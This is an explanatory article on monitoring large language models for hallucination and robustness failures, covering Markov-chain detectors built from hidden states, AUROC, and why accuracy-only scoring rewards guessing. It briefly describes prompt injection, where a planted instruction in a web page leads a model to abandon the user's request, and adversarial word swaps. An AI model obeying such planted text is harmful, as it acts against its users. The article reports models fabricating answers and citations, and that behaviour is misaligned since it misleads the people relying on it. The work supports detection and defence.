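# Detecting abnormal behaviour in large language models: monitoring for robustness failures and hallucination

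## Robustness, hallucination and what a detector has to decide

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models, as do tools that write code, summarise documents or carry out tasks in a web browser. The models' output is nearly always fluent, even when it is wrong, so the style of an answer gives a reader little warning of errors. Researchers have therefore built detectors, which monitor a model in use and raise an alarm when its behaviour is likely to be abnormal, meaning that it fails a stated criterion. Most of this work concerns two kinds of failure. One is hallucination, where the model produces content that is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on. The other is a failure of robustness, where a model that normally behaves correctly stops doing so because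 someone has deliberately altered the input or because the input is unlike its training data.

### How a model writes, and what its hidden states are

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, illustrate this with the question of who is president of the USA. The model outputs "Joe", then "Biden" (with "Joe" now part of its input), then a marker that ends the answer. For a prompt $y_0$, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

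$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid y_0)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_0,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

No step in this loop checks whether the text is true. A high probability means that the answer is likely text given what the model learned in training, and likely text is often but not always true.

The model produces hidden states during each pass through the loop. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual architecture, in which a first layer converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of similar blocks then transforms that vector in turn. Each block contains a self-attention layer, which mixes in information from other tokens according to their relevance (in "A baby sat", the vector for "sat" draws more on "baby" than on "A"), and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. The vector that a layer produces for one token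 is a hidden state. Llama-7b, a small model whose internals Meta has opened to researchers, has 32 blocks that each produce 4,096 numbers per token, or 131,072 in all. The sequence of hidden states is called a trace, and an answer of 100 tokens produces a trace of about 13 million numbers.

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last of these hidden states, and the chosen token preserves very little of the information in them. This makes hidden states attractive to anyone building a detector, but whether they contain usable information about errors that the text lacks is a disputed empirical question.

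### One answer, several verdicts

A detector needs a trustworthiness criterion, the standard for judging the model's behaviour, before it can look for abnormal behaviour. Xie and colleagues define a safe model as one that produces no inappropriate or harmful output, but they acknowledge that the meaning depends on the task and may concern truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness or translation accuracy. An insult can be truthful and still fail on toxicity. A refusal to answer counts as truthful under their definition of truthfulness because it contains no false claim, but it fails if the criterion is a correct answer.

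A federal magistrate judge in New York had to fix such a criterion in 2026, when he sanctioned a lawyer 2,500 dollars over two briefs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reprints much of his ruling. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case by name, or if the case was not where the brief placed it and had nothing to do with the point at issue. He left out wrong page numbers and wrong case names. He also left out citations to a real case on the right topic whose holding the brief had "completely mischaracterized", although he thought these grossly misleading. Such a citation is normal if the criterion is that the case exists and abnormal if the criterion is that the case supports the claim. A detector that looked up case names in a database would pass it every time. (The lawyer never explained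 where the fabricated citations came from, so the ruling is better evidence about criteria than about any particular model.)

Hallucinations divide in a similar way. Song and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source, and extrinsic if it cannot be verified from the source. Suppose a model summarises a company report that records a loss. If the summary mentions a profit, the hallucination is intrinsic. If it adds that a strike caused the loss, and the report doesn't mention a strike, the hallucination is extrinsic. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a model that, when asked how the NASDAQ will move tomorrow, answers that it will rise.

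Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, also use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when there is only one. But they reserve "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. If the strike in the company summary really happened, it is a hallucination under Song and colleagues' definition but not under this one. Two teams using different definitions could therefore label the same summaries carefully and still disagree about which ones a detector should catch.

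*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines hallucination more broadly still, to include internally inconsistent content. It also distinguishes confabulation, where a model without sufficient knowledge gives arbitrary answers that conflict when someone repeats the question. A false claim learned from training data would be a hallucination but not a confabulation, since the model may repeat it identically every time.

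### Altered and unfamiliar inputs

Robustness concerns how a model handles its input. In an adversarial perturbation, an attacker changes a few words of a text to flip the model's answer while keeping the meaning the same for a human reader. A model might label the review "a moving and funny film" as positive, then label it negative after an attacker replaces "moving" with "stirring". Song and colleagues take their adversarial cases from AdvGLUE++, a collection of texts generated by attacking three open models. A newer attack, prompt injection, targets models that act on a user's behalf. The attacker plants an instruction in a web page or document, and the model follows it instead of the user's request.

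An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the developers built the model or the detector, and it need not come from an attacker. Song and colleagues' examples are sentences from film reviews rewritten in a Shakespearean style, at the level of single words and of whole sentences. If $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label, the joint probability factors as $p(y,x)=p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$, and a shift can affect either factor. The rewriting shifts $p(x)$, the distribution of input text, and is meant to leave $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged, since a favourable review is still favourable in Elizabethan English.

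The idea is harder to apply to large language models than to older classifiers, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained and there is too much of it to search. Some researchers avoid this problem by collecting texts that date from after training ended. These test sets become outdated as soon as developers train the next model on newer text.

In both cases, an unusual input does not always cause a failure, and a capable model may classify the Shakespearean review correctly. A detector that learns to recognise altered or unfamiliar inputs therefore flags a risk factor for abnormal behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. That can still be useful, since an operator may prefer to reject a manipulated input regardless of how the model would have handled it. But scores for detecting strange inputs and for detecting wrong answers measure different things, even when both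 are called robustness.

### How often current models fail

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from below 1 per cent to 86 per cent. Much of that spread comes from testers' choices about what to ask and what to count.

At the low end, AIgazine relays figures from OpenAI's documentation of its model GPT-5.2. About 0.8 per cent of claims were incorrect, but 5.8 per cent of responses contained at least one major error. The prompts imitated ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and another AI model with web access graded the responses. The second rate is higher because a response contains many claims, and it is the one that applies to a user who reads whole answers.

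The high end comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. In April 2026, karozieminski's *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?* reported a hallucination rate of 86 per cent for GPT-5.5, 50 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, so it does not mean that 86 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers were false. hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises a multilingual test on which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was wrong on 12.1 per cent of questions and answered "Unsure" on 55.2 per cent. Using AA-Omniscience's denominator raises the 12.1 per cent to about 18 per cent.

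Newer models have improved on some of these measures, though not evenly. OpenAI tested Astra, its flagship of September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. OpenAI warns that it deliberately chose cases prone to hallucination, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday use. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

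Robustness has improved more clearly, at least on developers' own tests. In OpenAI's automated tests of indirect prompt injection, where the hostile instruction is in third-party content, the share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent with Astra. An outside company, Gray Swan, ran 1,810 hand-picked attacks, with several attempts at each scenario. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to the risk from a determined attacker, because it allows for repeated attempts.

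Courts have documented the harm from undetected hallucinations more fully than most institutions. In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases that a defence lawyer cited in one brief did not exist. According to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), he submitted more false citations even after the court had demanded an explanation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and a later order required the lawyer himself to pay 38,877.59 dollars in fees and costs. By his own account, he had put the brief through three rounds of review by AI tools, which missed the false citations, and had never checked the citations himself.

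The case is one of many. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected about 1,600 court documents with AI hallucinations from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States. The collection relies on volunteers to send in examples, so it can't be used to estimate how often these errors occur, and it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

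### Why training and scoring favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that fluent falsehoods persist because of how models learn and how developers grade them.

The first half starts from facts that follow no pattern. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. Spelling has rules that a model can pick up from examples, but a birthday that is missing from the training data cannot be worked out from other birthdays. To make this precise, the authors imagine a classification task: given a plausible statement, decide whether it is valid or an error, where half the test cases are valid statements and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as such a classifier if one sets a cut-off on the probability that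 it assigns to the statement. They then prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the rate at which the model generates errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the rate at which the classifier misjudges whether a statement is valid. $V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies at the cut-off. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates, and the standard training objective tends to keep $\delta$ small. When both are small, a model generates errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges statements. If it cannot tell true birthdays from false ones at all, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is near one half, and nearly every birthday it produces will be wrong.

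A related bound links the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20 per cent of birthday questions. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so the argument does not depend on models copying mistakes from the internet.

It depends on the model being a base model, meaning one that has been through only this first stage of training. According to the paper, hallucination is not inevitable. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Why, then, does later training not push models further towards saying "I don't know" when they lack an answer?

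Their answer, the second half of the argument, is the way that tests award points. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p$, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a guess is the better bet whenever $p$ is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that the authors examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They propose a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, stated openly in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

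$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p>t$. With $t=0.9$ an error costs nine points, and it pays to answer only above 90 per cent confidence.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and withholds both answers if they disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer optimising for accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty for errors, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than a program that answered "I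 don't know" to every question would have done.

The experiment shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much that reward has shaped the models companies release, and the authors call their set-up stylised. Still, the safeguard they tested is a small detector, and their result suggests one reason a working detector might go unused.

### Access, scores and thresholds

What a detector can use depends on who runs it. Xie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

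- **Black-box:** the detector has only the prompt and the model's text.
- **Grey-box:** it also has a limited part of the internal information, typically the probabilities of the output tokens.
- **White-box:** it has the internal data, including hidden states, attention values and the network's weights.

A company that uses a closed model through an API usually has black-box access and sometimes grey-box access. Only the model's developer, or someone running a model with published weights, can use white-box methods. LUNA, which models the sequence of a language model's internal states as a Markov chain, has therefore so far needed open models such as Llama.

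At every level, the detector uses a scoring function to give each case a number and raises an alarm if that score is at least a threshold $\lambda$. Some methods score normality instead. Song and colleagues, for example, describe out-of-distribution detection as estimating how probable the input is under the training distribution and raising an alarm when the estimate falls below $\lambda$. An alarm is true if the case is abnormal and false if it is normal. An abnormal case without an alarm is a miss.

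A detector might score six answers that a human has labelled, giving the three abnormal ones 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the three normal ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. No threshold separates the two groups, because the normal answer at 0.7 scores higher than two of the abnormal ones.

| Threshold | True alarms (of 3 abnormal) | False alarms (of 3 normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 1 |
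| 0.25 | 3 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, both true and false. To compare detectors without settling on one threshold, researchers plot the true-alarm rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold is lowered. The curve is called the receiver operating characteristic, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. The three abnormal and three normal answers in the example make nine such pairs. The abnormal answer at 0.9 ranks above all three normal ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each rank above all but the one at 0.7. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5, and one that ranked every abnormal case above every normal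 case would reach 1.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six by ten would leave it at 0.78, although a threshold of 0.5 would then never raise an alarm. The AUROC also doesn't change with how rare failures are in use, although their rarity strongly affects the share of alarms that are false. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, which requires deciding how much each kind of error matters. If a false answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, and withholding an answer does neither, the operator should withhold every answer with more than a 10 per cent chance of being false. That rule needs scores that match the actual probability of a false answer, and even a detector with an AUROC of 1 may not produce them.

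## Modelling a language model's internal path as a Markov chain

A white-box detector has to turn a trace of millions of numbers into a single score. One family of detectors treats the trace as a path. Its designers divide the space of possible hidden states into regions, called abstract states, and replace each hidden state with the label of its region. An answer then becomes a string such as AABBC. They count the transitions between successive labels across many such strings and use the counts to define a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each state is fixed and depends only on the current state.

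### The case for following the path

In *PoLLMgraph*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) suggest that hallucinations are probably driven by transitions between a model's internal states as it writes. Earlier white-box detectors mostly used the hidden state of a single token, usually the last one in the answer. But a language model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so an early error affects the rest of the answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect the whole sequence of states to reveal more about such an error than the final state does.

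Later work has made the idea more specific. *HalluSAE* (2026) describes generating an answer as movement over an energy landscape. In this account, a factual answer stays in a low-energy region, a "truth attractor", while in a hallucination the internal state jumps abruptly to a high-energy plateau and stays there. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It takes the model's internal activation at the end of each sentence and assumes that a few unobserved regimes, which tend to persist, govern how the activations change from one sentence to the next. Both accounts are hypotheses. If either is right, a failure happens at some point in the sequence, and a detector that uses the sequence should have an advantage over one that doesn't.

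A Markov chain is also readable, unlike a raw trace, because a chain with a few dozen states fits on a page. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters the steps of written-out reasoning and plots the transition probabilities between clusters. Clusters concerned with setting up a problem mostly come at the start of a sequence, and those concerned with synthesis mostly come at the end. The states of a chain can therefore correspond to phases of work that a person would recognise, but this does not show that they separate right answers from wrong ones.

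Detectors for neural networks have typically dealt with one criterion at a time, such as adversarial robustness. Song and colleagues argue that a number can express how well a model meets any such criterion, so they propose building the chain by the same procedure each time and attaching the numbers that the criterion requires. A Markov chain can also use states other than a model's hidden states. *ProbGuard* (2025), for example, builds one over symbolic descriptions of what an AI agent is doing.

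The method needs white-box access, which is an obvious drawback. Zhu and colleagues reply that the company running a model already has this access and is usually responsible for catching the model's errors.

### Automata from recurrent networks

The method is older than large language models. It comes from work on recurrent networks, the usual architecture for text and speech before the present one. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state vector. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, write one step as

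$$(s_{i+1},\,y_i)=f(s_i,\,x_i),$$

so the current state $s_i$ and the input $x_i$ fully determine the output $y_i$ and the next state. Since around 1990, researchers have tried to replace such networks with finite automata, machines that have a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

An automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to accept strings with an even number of 1s. If a network learns the same task, its state vectors might also gather into two groups. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls the general form of this idea the clustering hypothesis. To extract an automaton, a researcher runs many strings through the network, clusters the state vectors, and notes where each symbol leads from each cluster. Often the same symbol leads from one cluster to two different ones, because the cluster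 contains vectors that the network treats differently. The researcher then has to resolve the conflict.

The number of clusters matters a lot. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports 130 extractions for each of several grammars, using ten networks with different starting values and 3 to 15 clusters. Some settings failed often, but using enough clusters could offset the effect of the starting values. Longer inputs also cause problems. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) cites an earlier finding by Zeng and Smyth that the clustering hypothesis became unstable as sequences grew longer.

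Du and colleagues, working on speech recognition, avoided the conflicts by allowing several successors and recording how often each one occurred. They compressed the state vectors, divided the compressed space into a grid, and counted the network's moves between cells under different inputs. They then used the grid to generate test recordings that would push the network into cells and transitions that earlier tests had not reached. A follow-up system, DeepStellar, used the same construction to detect adversarial inputs. *DeepSeer* (2023) cites work in which abstract states gave the same prediction as the recurrent network on 97 per cent of test data. That is good evidence that a small model can imitate a larger one, but most of this research concerned classifiers, which produce one label per text rather than the hundreds of tokens a chatbot produces on any subject.

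The change of architecture also weakens the case for a Markov chain. A recurrent network carries forward only its state vector. In a current language model, self-attention draws on every earlier token, so the hidden states for the current token do not determine the next ones, even if the next token is known. The assumption that only the current state matters is therefore an approximation even before the state space is divided into regions.

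Markov chains for language models also lose information about the input. An automaton has a separate rule for each input symbol, and Du and colleagues kept a version of this by letting the transition probabilities depend on the input. Wei, Wu and Sun (2025) point out in *ReGA* that a language model's vocabulary is too large for this. The chains therefore record the model's moves between regions but not which token it was processing.

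### Building the chain

LUNA begins with a reference set of texts chosen for the criterion. Song and colleagues run the language model on these texts and save the vectors that its blocks output for every token. They then compress these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and describes each vector by its position along the first $k$ directions.

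The analysis keeps the largest variation in the data, without using information about which answers were true. Suppose answers about law lie far from answers about cookery, while true and false answers about law lie close together. With a small $k$, the compressed vectors may then preserve an answer's subject but not whether it was true.

Song and colleagues divide the compressed space in one of two ways. The first is a grid, which cuts each of the $k$ dimensions into $m$ equal intervals and so has $m^k$ cells. Their grids range from 125 cells (3 dimensions with 5 intervals each) to about 577 billion (10 dimensions with 15 intervals each). A reference set of 10,000 answers with 100 tokens each would contain a million hidden states, so it could occupy at most one in about 577,000 cells of the largest grid. When a new answer enters a cell that the reference set left empty, the chain contains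 no data for judging it.

The alternative is clustering, which forms groups only where hidden states occur. Song and colleagues use k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $n$ centres, and Gaussian mixture models, which fit $n$ overlapping bell-shaped distributions. With clustering, they keep far more dimensions (512, 1,024 or 2,048) and use far fewer abstract states (200, 400 or 600).

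Once every hidden state has a label, the transition probabilities follow from counting. If $N(a\to b)$ is the number of observed moves from state $a$ to state $b$, then

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{N(a\to b)}{\sum_{c}N(a\to c)}.$$

Suppose a reference set contains three normal traces, AAB, ABB and ABC. Three of the four transitions from A go to B, and one stays in A. One of the two transitions from B stays in B, and the other goes to C.

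| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No trace continues after C, so the chain has no probabilities for that row.

Merging hidden states into regions can distort these numbers. Suppose B contains two kinds of hidden state, one that always stays in B and one that always leads to C. The table's 0.5 is then wrong for both, and a trace's earlier history might indicate which kind it had reached. In 1960, Kemeny and Snell stated the condition for avoiding this problem, which they called lumpability. It requires all the states within a region to have the same probability of moving to any given other region. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on where to inspect multi-step processes, notes that using more regions can always satisfy the condition. When the chain is estimated from data, however, smaller regions receive fewer visits, so their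 probabilities become less reliable.

As an alternative to the plain chain, Song and colleagues fit a hidden Markov model. This adds a layer of unobserved states, of which they try 100, 200 and 400. The unobserved states follow a Markov chain, and each one emits abstract states with certain probabilities, so two regions that play the same part in many traces can come from the same unobserved state. The Baum–Welch algorithm estimates the probabilities by alternating between two steps. It works out which unobserved states probably produced the observed traces, and then it adjusts the probabilities to make those traces more likely. (In LUNA's tests the extra layer did not help, and the best detectors all used the plain chain.)

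Before using a chain, Song and colleagues check it with twelve measures. Coverage, for example, measures how many of the states and transitions in new data are missing from the chain, and sensitivity measures whether a small change in a hidden state moves it into another region. The measures describe how compact, stable and well fitted the chain is. None of them involves comparing the chain's predictions with the text the language model then writes, which is the kind of comparison that produced the 97 per cent figure for recurrent networks, so the claim that the chain imitates the language model remains largely untested. A detector may not need close imitation, though, because its scores only have to differ between normal and abnormal cases.

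### Attaching truthfulness or robustness to the chain

A chain built this way contains no information about what counts as a failure. Song and colleagues add this information through semantics binding, in which they give each abstract state or transition a number that measures how well the language model meets the criterion there.

For truthfulness, they attach the number to states. They first label each reference answer as true or false. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, a version of GPT-3 trained to judge answers provides the labels. On programming tasks, an answer counts as true if the code passes all its tests. Every hidden state in an answer gets that answer's label, and the value of an abstract state is the average label of the hidden states that fall in it. If the model visits region B eight times, six of them in true answers, B has a truthfulness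 of 0.75.

The inherited labels are crude. Song and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Water vapor is denser than air", which is false. The hidden states for "Water vapor" count against the regions they fall in, even though the answer has not yet gone wrong. The method relies on many answers to even this out. A region that true and false answers visit equally often gets a value near the overall share of true answers in the reference set, so it does not help to judge whether a new answer is true.

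To judge a new answer with $n$ tokens, Song and colleagues average the values of the states $a_1,\dots,a_n$ that it passes through:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\theta(a_t),$$

where $\theta(a)$ is the truthfulness of state $a$. If A, B and C have values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, the trace ABC scores 0.5. The answer about water vapour scores 0.04 in their example, low enough for an alarm. Its lowest value, 0.01, belongs to the state at the word "denser". An operator could use this to find the part of an answer that deserves checking.

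For robustness, Song and colleagues instead score each transition by its probability. They reason that a frequent transition suggests that similar sequences occurred in the reference data, whereas a rare one suggests unfamiliar input. This suits the detection of out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, because the aim there is to find unfamiliar input. The method needs examples of normal input but no labels for correct and incorrect answers. Frequency would be a poor guide to truth, because a widely repeated misconception may produce common transitions.

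In the small chain above, the trace ABB has transition probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, which average 0.625. The trace AAC averages 0.125, because A to A has probability 0.25 and A to C, which never occurred, has probability 0. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would accept ABB and raise an alarm for AAC. Song and colleagues show the same pattern with a film review that scores 0.78 originally and 0.34 after a Shakespearean rewriting.

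Averaging penalises an impossible step only mildly. The probability of a whole trace under the chain is the product of its transition probabilities, which is zero for AAC. The average is still 0.125 because the ordinary first step partly offsets the second. In a trace with 100 transitions, one that never occurred in the reference data lowers the average by at most 0.01, so a short attack in a long document could leave the score almost unchanged.

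The averages also depend on how the space is divided. Each move out of a region with 50 equally likely successors adds 0.02 to the sum, however normal the move is. A finer partition tends to produce more such regions, so a threshold chosen for one chain does not suit another.

Song and colleagues use the same procedure throughout, but they build a separate chain for each criterion and interpret it differently for truthfulness and robustness. Each new criterion needs its own data and settings, and truthfulness also needs its own labels.

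Wei and colleagues deliberately give up some of this generality with their system, ReGA, which detects only harmful content. They object that LUNA needs between hundreds and millions of abstract states because it tries to represent everything in the hidden states at once. They collect harmless examples, such as a question about the three primary colours, and harmful ones, such as a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. They record hidden states only from the middle layer, because they reason that early layers hold low-level features and that whether the model refuses or complies may already be determined by the late layers. They use principal component analysis to reduce the hidden states to between 8 and 64 dimensions, then cluster the results, count transitions, and attach safety scores to both states and transitions.

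This should produce a smaller and more relevant chain if harmfulness is the main difference between the examples. The analysis still uses no labels, however, and in the examples Wei and colleagues print, the harmless and harmful texts come from two separate collections. Some of the directions it finds may therefore reflect differences in style or subject between the collections.

### One model for true answers and another for false ones

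LUNA's truthfulness score uses the values of the states and makes no use of the transition probabilities. Zhu and colleagues bring the transitions back by estimating a separate Markov chain for each verdict. They prepare the traces much as in LUNA, with 1,024 principal components and 250 abstract states by default. Let $y=1$ stand for a hallucinated answer and $y=0$ for a factual one, and let $o_1,\dots,o_n$ be the abstract states of the answer. The probability of the trace under a given verdict is

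$$\Pr(o_{1:n}\mid y)=\Pr(o_1\mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}\Pr(o_t\mid o_{t-1},y).$$

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the verdict:

$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n})\propto \Pr(y)\,\Pr(o_{1:n}\mid y).$$

As an example, suppose the traces AAB, ABB and ABC come from factual answers, and AAC, ACC and ABC come from hallucinated ones. All six traces begin in A. In the hallucinated set, one of the four moves out of A goes to B, and the only move out of B goes to C. For a new answer with the trace ABC, the probability of the trace is $0.75\times 0.5=0.375$ under the factual chain and $0.25\times 1=0.25$ under the hallucinated chain. If factual and hallucinated answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the new answer is hallucinated is $0.25/(0.25+0.375)=0.4$.

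The detector multiplies the probabilities, so a single transition can determine the result. The trace AAC has probability zero under the factual chain, so the detector would call it a hallucination with certainty, based on only three reference traces. Sparse data make this a practical concern. A chain with 250 states has 62,500 possible transitions, and Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their method works with fewer than 100 labelled answers. If 82 answers had 20 tokens each, they would supply only 1,558 transitions to divide between two chains. Most of the transition probabilities would be zero unless the designer replaced the zeros with small positive numbers.

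Zhu and colleagues also use a hidden Markov model, with 100 unobserved states $s_t$ that emit the abstract states $o_t$. They fit it with the Baum–Welch algorithm, ignoring the verdicts. They then use the Viterbi algorithm to find the most likely sequence of unobserved states behind each reference trace, and count how often each state occurs in hallucinated and in factual answers. These counts give $\Pr(s_t\mid y)$.

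The same quantity gives each word a score, which makes the detector's errors easier to study. When asked for a fact that only Trump supporters know to be true, one model replied that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. No word in the reply scored above 0.03, and the detector classified the reply as factual. It also flagged some correct answers, including one about eating watermelon seeds. Zhu and colleagues think that unusual combinations of words may trigger these false alarms, which would mean the detector is partly responding to how unfamiliar the text is.

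### Where the order of the states drops out

Both teams present their methods as ways to analyse how a model's internal state changes over time, but the final score for hallucination leaves out much of the information about the order of those changes.

In LUNA, with the values used above, the traces ABC, CBA and BCA all have an average truthfulness of 0.5, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. The transition score for robustness does depend on order. It is 0.625 for ABC but zero for CBA, because neither of CBA's transitions occurred in the reference traces. However, this score uses only the order of neighbouring states, so the traces ABAA and AABA, which contain the same three transitions in a different sequence, always receive the same average.

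For PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov model the result takes a short derivation. The full formula for the verdict is

$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n})\propto \Pr(y)\sum_{s_{0:n}}\Pr(s_0\mid y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y)\,\Pr(o_t\mid s_t,y),$$

where the sum runs over all possible sequences of unobserved states. The term $\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t-1},y)$ links each state to the one before it, and it is the only part of the formula that does so. To simplify prediction, Zhu and colleagues replace it with $\Pr(s_t\mid y)$, and replace $\Pr(o_t\mid s_t,y)$ with $\Pr(o_t\mid s_t)$. Each factor then involves a single unobserved state, so the sum over sequences splits into separate sums, one for each token. The sum over $s_0$ equals one and drops out. This leaves

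$$\Pr(y\mid o_{1:n})\propto \Pr(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}g_y(o_t),\qquad g_y(o)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s\mid y)\,\Pr(o\mid s).$$

Here $g_y(o)$ is the overall probability of seeing abstract state $o$ in an answer with verdict $y$. It is the same at every position, because the counts behind $\Pr(s\mid y)$ pool all the positions in the reference answers. Multiplication doesn't depend on order either, so rearranging the abstract states leaves the score unchanged. If $n_o$ is the number of times that the answer visits state $o$, the formula becomes

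$$\log\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid o_{1:n})}{\Pr(y=0\mid o_{1:n})}=\log\frac{\Pr(y=1)}{\Pr(y=0)}+\sum_{o}n_o\log\frac{g_1(o)}{g_0(o)}.$$

Each visit to a region adds a fixed weight for or against classifying the answer as a hallucination. This is a naive Bayes classifier, which simple spam filters use to score an email by its words, ignoring their order. Suppose that factual answers visit A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and that hallucinated answers visit them with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A visit to A then leaves the odds of a hallucination unchanged, and a visit to B halves them. If the odds start even, the paths ABB, BAB and BBA all give odds of one to four, or a probability of 0.2.

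Order still matters indirectly. The Baum–Welch and Viterbi algorithms use the sequence of states to fit the hidden Markov model, so order affects which regions share an unobserved state and what weight each region receives. Each of the language model's hidden states also depends on earlier tokens through self-attention, so rearranging the words of an answer would change the hidden states, which might then fall in different regions. The derivation applies only to what the detector does once it has the list of regions. From that list, LUNA's truthfulness score and PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov score both measure which regions the language model visited and how often.

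Averaging over states fits poorly with the more ambitious claims about internal dynamics, such as the account in *HalluSAE*, in which a model's state jumps at some point and does not return. In LUNA's terms, an answer might pass through 90 states with a truthfulness of 0.8 and then 10 states with a truthfulness of 0.1, giving an average of 0.73. An answer with the same 10 low values scattered throughout has the same average, although only the first answer shows the lasting change that is supposed to mark a hallucination.

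Some designs keep more of the order of states. PoLLMgraph's plain Markov version keeps the order of neighbouring states. LUNA's grid can use a sliding window of two or three steps, so that each abstract state describes a short run of hidden states. If the window preserves their order, the trace ABC becomes AB followed by BC, while CBA becomes CB followed by BA, so the two traces can receive different truthfulness scores.

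*PRISM* (2026) uses a Markov chain of order $m$, in which the next state depends on the previous $m$ states. It has only four states, each a category of reasoning step such as analysis or verification. Another language model assigns these categories from the text. A second-order chain therefore needs a table with 16 rows, one for each pair of previous states. With LUNA's 400 clusters, it would need 160,000 rows, and nearly all of them would be empty for most reference sets.

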